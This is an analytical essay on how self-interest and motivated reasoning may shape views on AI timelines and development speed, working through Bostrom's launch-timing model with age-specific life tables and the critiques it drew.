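# Self-interest and motivated reasoning in views on AI timelines and the speed of AI development

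## The question and its terms

People who forecast when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive, or who argue about how fast companies should build it, usually have a personal stake in the answer. Some expect advanced AI to speed up medicine so much that anyone alive at the time could live for centuries. Some expect it to kill everybody, and many think either could happen. Stakes this large may affect what people predict and recommend. One way this could happen is through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which a person reaches or defends a belief partly because they want it to be true, without intending to deceive anyone. Personal stakes could influence both those who want faster development and those who want slower development, and the same tests ought to apply to both.

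In *Saying the quiet part out loud*, posted in November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss rationality and the dangers of AI, a user called "disturbance" was unusually frank about his personal stake in when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can) arrives. He wanted to balance caution against recklessness by having AGI arrive at the last moment when he and the people close to him would still be alive. Researchers may use the time until then to make the system safer, but if it came any later he would be dead. The right date on this view depends on life expectancy, so it differs between an eighty-year-old and a twenty-year-old, and he saw that this sets age groups against each other. Someone has to decide who gets left behind, and he could think of no fair way to compensate them.

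He called the opinion almost taboo. He had never met anyone who voiced it, had found no discussion of it on the forum, and had met suspicion or hostility when he raised it at meetups, though he said he might have misread the reactions. He thought the view was consistent and close to how most people value their own families. It conflicts with longtermism, the position that people in the far future deserve great weight in today's decisions, which many people in those circles hold. He guessed that if admitting to the view brings disapproval, some people may be hiding it from others or from themselves. He thought it might also explain some of the disagreement between those who want to pause AI development and the "effective accelerationists", an online movement for speeding it up.

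*Saying the quiet part out loud* offers this as a conjecture, with an anonymous poll attached, and its author said he had no idea how plausible it was. One reason he gave to doubt it is that accelerationists mostly post anonymously already, so they have less to lose by being candid. Silence is also equally consistent with many people hiding the view and with hardly anyone holding it.

The replies under the post already contain much of the later argument. One reader answered that most decent people would give up their own lives to save their civilisation from extinction. Another, who was fairly young, agreed completely with the author's statement but still supported a pause, because they felt sure that AGI built soon would kill everyone and wanted some more years first. So the wish to stay alive is a reason to favour delay if the danger seems great enough.

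The idea was also older than the 2023 post implied. Tim Urban published it in January 2015, near the end of a long essay on superintelligence on his blog, Wait But Why. When Urban considers the species, all he wants is for everyone to be incredibly careful, however long that takes, because humanity probably gets one attempt and the lives of the next million years depend on it. When he thinks about not dying, human art starts to seem overrated to him, other people's laughter seems annoying, and the future millions "aren't actually hoping for anything because they don't exist". He then thinks that so much caution may be unnecessary, and that it would be "a massive bummer" if death were cured just after he died. He reports going back and forth like this for a month.

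Urban means the passage to be funny, and one writer's account of his own moods is weak evidence about anyone else's. Still, the thought of death changes his sense of who counts, while he keeps the same dates for superintelligence and doesn't recalculate the odds of disaster. The essay gives 2060 as the median expert's guess and 2045 as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's.

### What the forecasts are about

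Transformative AI is AI able to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition follows *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Karnofsky (2016) wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky wanted a term that did not depend on whether machines resemble human minds. His more detailed definition covers three kinds of AI. The first could do all the work of human scientists in developing some epoch-making technology. The second could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of all wages in 2016. The third consists of surveillance or weapons systems powerful enough to drive a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

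Readers tend to imagine a smaller change than "transformative AI" is meant to describe. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" for some of the confusion and charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to correct it. Those measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did as a result of the Black Death or the two world wars. The concept's exact boundaries are still vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would take for an advance in AI to bring about change on that scale. Open Philanthropy has nevertheless kept the term, and its *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that it was renaming its AI programme Navigating Transformative AI.

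AGI and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human level in nearly every field) are mostly narrower ideas than transformative AI. Almost any system that deserved either name would be transformative, but a transformative system might excel in only a few areas. A surveillance system, for example, could transform the world without lengthening anyone's life. People who hope AI will help them live longer are hoping for AI that does medical research or makes other people's medical research much faster. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2040" does not specify whether the forecaster expects that kind of AI, which makes their stake harder to work out.

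An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. A careful forecast assigns probabilities to a range of dates. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10 per cent, which is compatible with thinking that it probably would not arrive by 2036. Two people who seem to disagree about the date may have similar forecasts but be quoting different points from them.

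The catastrophe probability, p, is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone. People often call it p(doom), though in conversation that label can also cover lesser disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, grants that the launch may really be a gradual series of advances and deployments, but he treats it as a single event to make the trade-off easier to see. The value of p can also vary with the launch date. If safety research makes progress, the same person can consistently think that p is high for a launch this year and low for a launch in 2050.

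Radical life extension is medicine that stops or reverses ageing, so that people could live for centuries. It would not make anyone immortal, since accidents and violence would still kill. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil telling an audience in 2024 that by 2029 medicine would give a diligent person back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passes, and that after 2029 it would give back more than a year. He calls this point longevity escape velocity, and reaching it does not require a finished cure. Anyone who accepts the idea has a reason to want to live until a particular date, even if the treatments available then are still poor.

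The last term, the person-affecting view, is a moral position that counts the interests of people who exist now, but not the value of bringing future people into existence. Urban's quip about future people who hope for nothing expresses this view. Bostrom contrasts it with an impersonal perspective that counts every generation that might ever live. From that perspective, extinction is so large a loss that some decades of delay matter little in comparison. On the person-affecting view, delay also does serious harm, because people die while they wait, at a rate Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day from all causes.

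Someone who takes the person-affecting view is concerned with what would be good for the roughly eight billion people now alive, most of them strangers. This is easy to confuse with selfishness, but the two can lead to different preferences. For example, a healthy twenty-year-old student might want AI sooner for the sake of the old and the sick, even though her own chances would be better if everyone waited for a safer system.

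### Interest, wish, belief and statement

People arguing about motives in this field tend to conflate what would benefit a person, what the person wants, what the person believes, and what the person says. These can differ widely, as an invented case shows.

Ruth is 74, has a weak heart, and advises a parliamentary committee on technology. Suppose it is true that a successful launch would lead to radical life extension and that p is modest. An early launch would then give Ruth the most expected years of life, because she is unlikely to survive a long wait. It would therefore be in her prudential interest, meaning that it would be best for her own life, whether or not she knows it or wants it.

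Ruth wants a late launch. She has a six-year-old granddaughter who can easily wait thirty years for a safer system, and she cares more about the girl's future than about her own. She has read the technical literature and thinks transformative AI will most likely arrive around 2050. But at the committee's hearing, she says it could arrive within five years. She does give that a small chance, so she isn't lying. She has picked the part of her forecast that seems most likely to make the members act.

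An observer who knew only Ruth's age, health and testimony might make the plausible mistake of concluding that a sick woman was predicting the rescue she hoped for. Nearly every part of that conclusion is wrong. A second observer, who learned that she favours delay, might admire her for sacrificing her own chances. That would be closer to the truth, unless she regards anti-ageing medicine as a fantasy, in which case she doesn't believe she is giving anything up.

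Bostrom explains in a footnote why people's stated preferences need not follow their prudential interests. People differ in how risky they think AGI is and how good they think life after it would be. They care about relatives and sometimes about future generations. Some would gain glory, profit or influence from speeding up AGI development. People can also misjudge their own interests, or adjust what they say to sound respectable.

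Even the prudential interest is harder to establish than Ruth's case suggests, because the case stipulated p and in reality nobody knows it. An analyst who says that a researcher would personally gain from speed is relying on an estimate of the danger, quite possibly one the researcher rejects. Two people of the same age and health, both keen to live as long as possible, could easily demand opposite policies out of self-interest if one put p at 2 per cent and the other at 95.

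### Two suspicions

Someone who calls a colleague's views on AI self-interested may be referring to how fast the colleague wants AI to be developed, or to the colleague's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. Evidence that self-interest shapes the colleague's preferred speed need not be evidence that it shapes the forecasts, or vice versa.

Asking for AI to be developed at a certain speed out of self-interest is not a mistake in reasoning. *Saying the quiet part out loud* admits to this motive in its opening line. It states what its author wants and why, so a critic who replies that he has no right to gamble with everyone else's future is objecting to his values. Bostrom openly makes the case on behalf of everyone now alive and calculates how much risk a longer life would justify. The argument has also reached people who build AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder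 of the AI company Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). Such a motive involves dishonesty only when someone wants speed for one reason and publicly gives another.

Forecasting is different, because the date on which transformative AI arrives depends on things like computing power, money and research ideas, not on the forecaster's age or fear of dying. If someone moves their estimate ten years earlier because they want to be alive for it, the estimate gets worse. The same is true if someone settles on a low p because they want speed, or a high one because they want a pause. The few forecasters with real influence over the date are a narrow exception. The head of a large laboratory who badly wants a system by 2030 may help to bring it about, and can fairly take that determination into account.

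Knowing that a forecaster has a personal stake in a forecast does little to settle whether the stake influenced it. Kurzweil, for example, expects longevity escape velocity by 2029, and *Machines of Loving Grace* reports his admission that dying before then "would be a setback". He is open about his interest in the date, but he could have arrived at it through reasoning that his own prospects did not influence.

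Urban's passage fits neither suspicion neatly, because he gets no fact wrong and does not openly ask for speed for his own sake. After thinking about his death, he quickly concludes that future people do not count, which would be a respectable reason for haste if he had reached it another way. Self-interest may partly act by shaping a person's moral views, which no later event can prove wrong. The two suspicions can also reinforce each other, because a low estimate of p gives someone who already wants haste a reason they can state in public.

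The difference matters to people who rely on experts and companies. If self-interest affects only what speakers recommend, a legislator can accept their forecasts, ignore their recommendations, and weigh the options herself. If it has affected the forecasts, she will be weighing the options with bad numbers, and doing so carefully won't correct them.

Karnofsky was in something like her position in 2016. Open Philanthropy relied partly on his forecast to decide how high a priority to give AI risk, and he found little in the data trends to base a forecast on. The answers in expert surveys seemed to him mostly off-the-cuff. He put more weight on long conversations with three technical advisers: Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. All three were also close friends of his, and he warned that they were not a representative sample.

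He also worried about the surveys, because people who engage with questions about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology and so lean towards short timelines. (He listed reasons why the surveys might err in the other direction too, such as respondents overlooking how fast the field was growing.) Part of that worry is about a selection effect, which arises when people with certain views are the ones who join a group or speak up, and not when the group changes their views. Asking a broader range of people would reduce this effect, but it would do much less about a bias from a wish nearly everyone shares, such as the wish to go on living.

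## Weighing a longer life against the risk of catastrophe

Someone who wants to go on living may have reason to want advanced AI soon or to want it delayed, depending on how many years it might add to their life, how likely it is to kill everyone, how quickly safety research is lowering that risk, and how likely they are to die of something else first. Bostrom combines these quantities in one calculation, using averages for everyone now alive, so his results don't exactly fit the young or the old.

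Some opponents of rapid development compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A player who survives is no better off than before, so even a small chance of a bullet is a good reason not to play. Bostrom objects that doing nothing isn't safe either, because everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced heart disease considering a bypass operation. Without it, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of death. The operation might kill her, but if it works, she gains many years in better health. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die before finding one.

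The surgical comparison is better on the point Bostrom cares about, since it includes the harm of waiting. It is worse in another respect, because the patient risks only her own life and can refuse the operation.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the calculation is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately, with probability p that it kills everyone, and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the world's median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

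Launching therefore gives 1,400 years with probability 1 − p, and nothing otherwise. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At exactly 97 per cent, the launch offers 3 per cent of 1,400 years, or 42 years, which is still slightly more than 40.

The limit depends on how the two lifespans compare. If the AI added only 20 years, because medicine improved but ageing continued, the comparison would be between 60 years and 40, and the limit would fall to 33 per cent. That is still well above the one-in-ten risk that Bostrom says some people already think wildly irresponsible. He also considers changes in the quality of life. If each year after the launch were twice as good as one before it, the limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 per cent.

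These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, so they are not arguments for speed, though they are easy to misread that way. Hardly anyone proposes never launching. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A person who puts p at 50 per cent would gain from an immediate launch if the only alternative were no launch, but might gain much more by waiting ten years.

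### Choosing a date

Bostrom's second model lets the launch happen at any time t, measured in years from now. Before the launch everyone faces a constant mortality hazard m0 = 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. After a successful launch the hazard drops to m1 = 1/1,400. Meanwhile safety research cuts the catastrophe probability by a fraction g each year, so that

p(t) = p0·e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

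Here p0 is the risk of launching today, and r is the yearly fall g converted to a continuous rate. A fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105. The expected years of life remaining, if the launch happens at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p(t))/m1.

The first term is the number of years of ordinary life that people can expect before the launch. It is a little less than t because some of them die before then. The second term is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

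The best date is the one at which waiting slightly longer neither adds to E nor subtracts from it. Differentiating gives

E′(t) = (e^(−m0·t)/m1)·[m1 + r·p(t) − m0·(1 − p(t))].

The factor in front of the bracket is always positive, so the bracket decides the matter. Another year's wait pays as long as

r·p + m1 > m0·(1 − p).

The term r·p on the left is roughly how much the risk falls over the year. The right side has the chance of dying during the year, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded, since a person loses little by dying before a launch that would have killed them anyway. The term m1 is the value of the year of ordinary life lived while waiting, which is 1/1,400 of the prize.

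Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the risk at which it is best to stop waiting, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The time it takes for the risk to fall that far is the optimal delay:

t* = (1/r)·ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough that launching at once is best. When safety research makes no progress, r is zero and the stopping point becomes 1 − m1/m0, the same 97 per cent limit as before.

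The starting risk p0 affects the launch date but not the level of risk at which someone would choose to launch. Suppose two people agree that research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, but one thinks the risk is now 20 per cent and the other thinks it is 99 per cent. Both would want to launch when their own estimate fell to the same level, but they would expect to reach it about 15 years apart.

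In the first case, p0 = 20% and g = 10%, so r is 0.1054 and the stopping point is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. The risk has to fall only from 20% to 18.6%, which takes ln(1.074)/0.1054 ≈ 0.67 years, so the optimal delay is about eight months.

The same result can be expressed in years of life. At the start, the risk is falling by about 2.1 percentage points a year, and each point is worth 14 years to a person who could live 1,400. At that rate, a year of waiting gains about 30.5 expected years, 29.5 from the lower risk and one of ordinary life. It loses 28, because there is a 2.5 per cent chance of missing a launch worth 80 per cent of 1,400 years. After twelve months, when the risk is down to 18 per cent, another year of waiting gains about 27.6 years in total and loses 28.7. Waiting therefore stops being worthwhile at some point during the first year.

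Working out E(t) for other dates shows how little the exact choice matters over the first few years:

| Wait before launch | Chance of being alive at launch | Catastrophe probability at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 1,120 |
| 8 months | 98% | 18.6% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 88% | 11.8% | 1,094 |
| 11 years | 76% | 6.3% | 1,006 |
| 30 years | 47% | 0.8% | 677 |

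Waiting the optimal eight months instead of launching today adds less than one expected year of life. Waiting five years reduces the total by about 2 per cent, and waiting thirty reduces it by 40 per cent. So a person who accepted these assumptions would have a weak interest in whether the launch came this year or in five years, and a strong interest in avoiding a delay of several decades.

The eight-month figure also depends heavily on the constant death rate. An annual rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million of the eight billion people now alive would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent. Real death rates start low and climb with age, so the constant rate makes the first years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. Using 0.8 per cent in the formula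 lowers the stopping point to about 6 per cent and lengthens the wait to nearly eleven years. That overcorrects, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but eight months is probably still too short for the population as a whole.

One reader of the version that Bostrom posted on LessWrong programmed the model and found an error in his table of optimal delays. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the table gives 14.3 years, duplicating the neighbouring entry, but the formula gives 31.4. The reader also worried that the model might never allow a launch, because if it prescribes a three-year delay today, it might prescribe another three years when someone runs it again next year. It would in fact prescribe two, because the risk will have fallen by then and the stopping point will not have changed.

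Another reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a million would have produced "launch immediately" in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but answered that his more elaborate models don't behave like that. The basic model doesn't either, because m1 is already so small that extending a lifespan of centuries hardly changes the best time to launch. Setting m1 to zero raises the stopping point only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent and shortens the wait from eight months to five. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait shrinks from 9.4 years to 9.1.

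### Earlier models, and whose deaths count

Bostrom became known for arguments that support the opposite conclusion. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he took into account everyone who might ever live. He now says it showed that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

Reducing existential risk is worth far more if future people count. *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom's fierce attack on Bostrom's 2026 paper, cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the same reduction would save 80 lives on average. The two Bostrom papers count different people, so they don't contradict each other, but someone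 who knew him as an advocate of patience could easily take the later one for a change of mind.

A model Binder published in 2021 falls between the two and shows why they differ. It weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger of going without its protection from engineered plagues and other threats to the whole species. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If the risk p falls exponentially at rate r, as in Bostrom's model, the condition is r·p = h·(1 − p), where h is humanity's yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Bostrom's own condition is the same except that it includes the small term m1 and uses the individual death rate instead of the extinction rate.

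If h is 0.1 per cent a year, and the starting risk and rate of progress stay at 20 per cent and 10 per cent, the stopping point falls to just under 1 per cent and the wait becomes 29 years. The AI and the safety research are the same as in the eight-month case, and only the harm from delay has changed. In Bostrom's model, one in forty people die each year during the wait. Binder's model leaves out individual deaths and includes a one-in-a-thousand annual risk to the whole species.

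Economists have found a similar sensitivity. In Charles Jones's 2024 model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the planner will tolerate much more cumulative risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

### Objections to counting only the living

The LessWrong user habryka had the longest argument with Bostrom. Habryka compared the person-affecting stance to asking what someone should do if they didn't want to die and didn't mind killing others to avoid it. The comparison is unfair because the person-affecting view counts those other people too.

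Habryka's other argument is harder to dismiss. He argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The arithmetic of the go/no-go model supports this. A venture might have a 1 per cent chance of giving its survivors another 1,400 years and a 99 per cent chance of leaving them with their usual 40. Survivors could expect 53.6 years on average, so the venture would raise life expectancy even if it carried a 25 per cent risk of killing everybody.

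Bostrom had already said, in reply to an earlier comment, that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He said it might be part of a more plausible view, or hold some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several ethical theories share the decision. He thinks that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study one element at a time. He replied to habryka that voters and governments mostly act on an even narrower view, since they care little about people in future millennia and not much about foreigners.

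Habryka disputed this, pointing to climate policy and to rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries. Habryka also thought any politician would call it catastrophic if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Another participant cited research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest terms did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The disagreement depends on how much present comfort or safety people would give up for later generations, which neither side showed.

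A reader's calculation suggests that even a modest sacrifice for future people would allow a much longer wait. If people were willing to lose 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of those who might come later, they would wait 11 years before launching in the worked case, instead of eight months, and still have about 1,008 expected years. They would wait at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table, and at least 28 if they were willing to give up half their life expectancy. The method is crude, because the reader fixed the size of the sacrifice and looked for the latest launch date it would allow, without asking whether future people would benefit enough to justify it. In the cases where safety research makes no progress, future people would get nothing. But the result follows from how slowly life expectancy falls after the best launch date, so it does not depend on counting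 trillions of future people at full weight, which many find hard to accept.

This line of objection doesn't matter to someone asking only about their own interest. A 50-year-old who wants to live as long as possible can work out which launch date gives her the most years without a theory of what she owes to the unborn, though she needs such a theory to decide what the world should do.

### Preferences and consent

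Jan Kulveit, commenting on the same post, attacked a different assumption, that people want only more good years for themselves. He argued that they also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that they may want to live in a world they understand. A calculation in life-years includes none of this. He thought the surgical analogy had turned into one where a social planner decides whether to operate and the patient's wishes don't matter.

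Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences. He said that concern for one's children favors delay, but concern for one's parents favors haste. He thought the wish that the world should not end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. On understanding the world, he said that most people already don't understand how most technology works, and that AI might explain it to them. He denied giving the decision to a planner, since the patient in the analogy makes the final choice and someone else can still set out the trade-offs for her.

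Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that an AI catastrophe may kill him before he reaches 65, doubts that ordinary people's preferences resemble Bostrom's calculation. He thinks that if most people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. He offers no survey to support this, and people's first reaction to an outlandish question may be a poor guide to what they would choose if the option were real.

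Haggstrom's argument about consent doesn't depend on survey results. He thinks nobody should take the most momentous step in history without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone's consent, which would amount to a ban. He complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

Bostrom's answer to Kulveit partly addresses this. He argues that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who ought to make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it matters how people might nudge them. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to act on the result. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the operation improves her chances.

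Haggstrom is less fair about the numbers. He describes the bargain as a longer life in exchange for a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies. In Bostrom's basic table, an immediate launch is the best choice at that level of risk, but only if safety research is making no progress, so that waiting achieves nothing. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 15.5 years, by which time the risk is 18.6 per cent. That differs from the bargain Haggstrom describes, though many people would find it appalling too.

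### Killing 97 per cent to lengthen the lives of 3

According to a footnote in the paper, p could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. One reader thought this defeated the argument. If only expected years count, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certainty that 97 per cent of people die and the remaining 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Almost anybody would call the second bargain monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future of humanity should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children. So it seems that people who reject the second bargain should also reject the first.

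Bostrom replied that he had never meant the model to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy goes up, and it doesn't account for how benefits are distributed or for most people valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. He added that there may be reasons to judge killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. Some egalitarians also object that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes.

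The reader was not satisfied and pointed out that the timing model also leads to launches at high risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the model's best launch date comes when it is still 32 per cent, which the formula confirms. The same comparison then applies, with about a third of humanity instead of 97 per cent.

Bostrom's point about killing does weaken the lottery argument. Much of the lottery's horror comes from someone choosing victims and killing them to benefit others, and a launch that everyone hopes will succeed is not like that. But "letting technology advance" makes the launch sound too passive, because the people who launch the system would be imposing a known risk of death on everyone else. The argument does not refute the arithmetic, but it gives a strong reason not to conclude that a launch is acceptable just because it raises average life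 expectancy.

### "Clear" or "plausible"

Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. Here the modest claim is that certain assumptions yield certain dates, and the bold one is that the world should hurry. Haggstrom calls the sentence that restricts the paper to existing people a "deniability clause". He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study this question now and leaving the impersonal analysis for a future that may never come if things go badly. Kulveit worried instead about other people, whom he expected to quote the paper in a motte-and-bailey way.

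On the forum, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper this way, and said that staying on message had never been one of his strengths. He writes in the paper that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In a preface to the forum post, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, stresses that other important factors would affect the overall best date, and admits he may never write the impersonal analysis.

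In the PDF on his website, Bostrom writes that once we look at both sides, it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum text, he writes only that this becomes "plausible". The forum text is presumably the later of the two, although both are labeled "version 1.0".

"Plausible" is the better word, because the models show what follows from given values of p, r and the length of life after a launch, and nobody knows those values. But he made the change in only one place. Both versions still say that the roulette analogy is clearly misplaced and that the conclusion about life expectancy holds even on highly pessimistic assumptions about the danger. On his own figures, it does not hold for some pessimists. Someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent and expects research to lower it by 1 per cent a year would do best to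 wait 35.5 years.

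## How age, health and the expected arrival date change the answer

The 40 remaining years of life in Bostrom's models are an average across all ages. Bostrom says the best launch date for a person's own life differs between people. Old people may well die soon if nothing changes, while the young and healthy can wait longer without much risk of dying before the launch. People whose lives are going badly could also reasonably accept more danger for a chance at something better. So, other things equal, he thinks the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

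He doesn't calculate how far apart their dates would be, but official life tables, which list the chance of dying at each age, make this possible.

### The best wait at each age

In the earlier worked case, a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that risk by 10 per cent a year. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a remaining life expectancy of 55 years for an American aged 25. The quickest way to adapt Bostrom's formula is to replace 40 with 55, which lowers m0 from 2.5 to 1.8 per cent a year. The optimal delay then rises from eight months to 3.3 years.

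That is still far too short. The formula's constant death rate overstates the danger of waiting for the population as a whole, and overstates it much more for the young. The real death rate at 25 is 0.094 per cent a year, about a nineteenth of the rate in the formula.

The remedy is to replace m0 with h(t), a hazard that changes as the person ages. If S(t) is the chance of still being alive after t years, the expected years of life are

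E(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) du + S(t)·(1 − p(t))/m1,

and another year's wait pays as long as

r·p(t) + m1 > h(t)·(1 − p(t)).

This is the earlier condition with h(t) in place of m0. It gives no simple formula for the optimal delay, but we can compare the two sides year by year. For a man who is 25 today, the left side will be 0.36 per cent when he is 44 and the right side 0.33 per cent, so waiting longer will still benefit him. At 45, the left side will be 0.33 per cent and the right side 0.34 per cent, so it no longer will. His optimal delay is 19.7 years.

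The same calculation for American men of other ages gives these results:

| Age now | Expected years left | Best wait with a constant death rate | Best wait with real death rates | Catastrophe probability at that launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 52.7 | 2.9 years | 19.7 years | 2.5% |
| 40 | 39.0 | 6 months | 13.5 years | 4.8% |
| 50 | 30.3 | None | 9.0 years | 7.7% |
| 60 | 22.1 | None | 4.9 years | 12% |
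| 70 | 14.9 | None | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 75 | 11.6 | None | None | 20% |

The constant rate gives the right wait for the 75-year-old but a badly wrong one for nearly everyone else. It makes the 25-year-old's wait almost seven times too short and gives men of 50 and 60 no wait at all. Women live longer than men and should wait longer, 23.5 years at 25 and 7.3 at 60. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* uses the higher death rates of 2022, which shorten men's waits somewhat, to 18.5 years at 25 and 4.2 at 60, and leave the wait at 75 at zero.

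Both tables use death rates from a single year. If medicine keeps improving at its usual pace, today's young people will be less likely to die in middle age than these rates imply, and their best wait will be longer. But the 19.7-year figure depends on safety research removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for two decades, which nobody has shown it can do.

### Illness and hardship

Under the condition for waiting, a person in the worked case gains from an immediate launch if their chance of dying in the next year is above about 2.7 per cent. American men reach that level at about 73 and women at about 76. A serious illness can put someone above it at any age. A 30-year-old with a disease that kills 5 per cent of patients a year has the same interest in an immediate launch as a man of nearly 80. Ruth, the 74-year-old adviser with the weak heart, is probably above the threshold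 too.

Hardship has much less effect unless it also shortens life. Suppose a 25-year-old man is so unhappy that he puts no value on the years before the launch. His optimal delay falls only from 19.7 years to 18.1, because he still has 1,400 good years to lose if the launch goes wrong, and waiting makes him more likely to get them. Bostrom notices a similar limit in his own models, where making life after the launch a thousand times better hardly changes the date compared with making it a few times better. So misery may justify accepting a gamble when the alternative is no launch at all, but it is a weak reason to launch this year instead of waiting.

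Poor people do tend to die earlier, however, and that matters more. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The difference in average remaining years is much smaller, because so many people in poor countries are young, but Bostrom says it doesn't disappear. Differences within one country can also be large. According to Arias and colleagues, a 25-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native has about a 10 per cent chance of dying before 45, against about 1 per cent for an Asian American of the same age. People of the same age can therefore have quite different interests in the launch date.

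Bostrom also says that people with higher discount rates, who care less about the far future, should want an early launch. This fits poorly with his own models, where discounting makes the best launch date later if AI only lengthens life, because it shrinks the value of distant centuries. Discounting makes the best date earlier only if life after the launch would also be much better.

### The conflict between age groups

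The author of *Saying the quiet part out loud* worried that an AGI date chosen to suit one generation would leave another behind. The life tables make it possible to say how much each would lose. These are the expected years of life for American men in the worked case:

| Age now | Launch now | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,120 | 1,230 | 1,290 | 1,325 |
| 50 | 1,120 | 1,205 | 1,223 | 1,107 |
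| 75 | 1,120 | 1,012 | 759 | 158 |

The 25-year-old would prefer to wait twenty years, and an immediate launch would shorten his expected life by 15 per cent. The 75-year-old would prefer to launch now, and a twenty-year wait would shorten his by 86 per cent. The older man has more to lose because he would almost certainly be dead before a delayed launch, while an immediate one would only worsen the younger man's odds. The 50-year-old does best with a date in between and would fare about equally well under either extreme.

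If the three men count equally and the aim is the largest total, the best whole number of years to wait is four. Prioritarians would not count them equally, because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view shortens the best timeline for the world, because the worse off have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain, and those who are old or sick can't wait for better odds. Doubling the 75-year-old's weight in the example cuts the best wait from four years to two.

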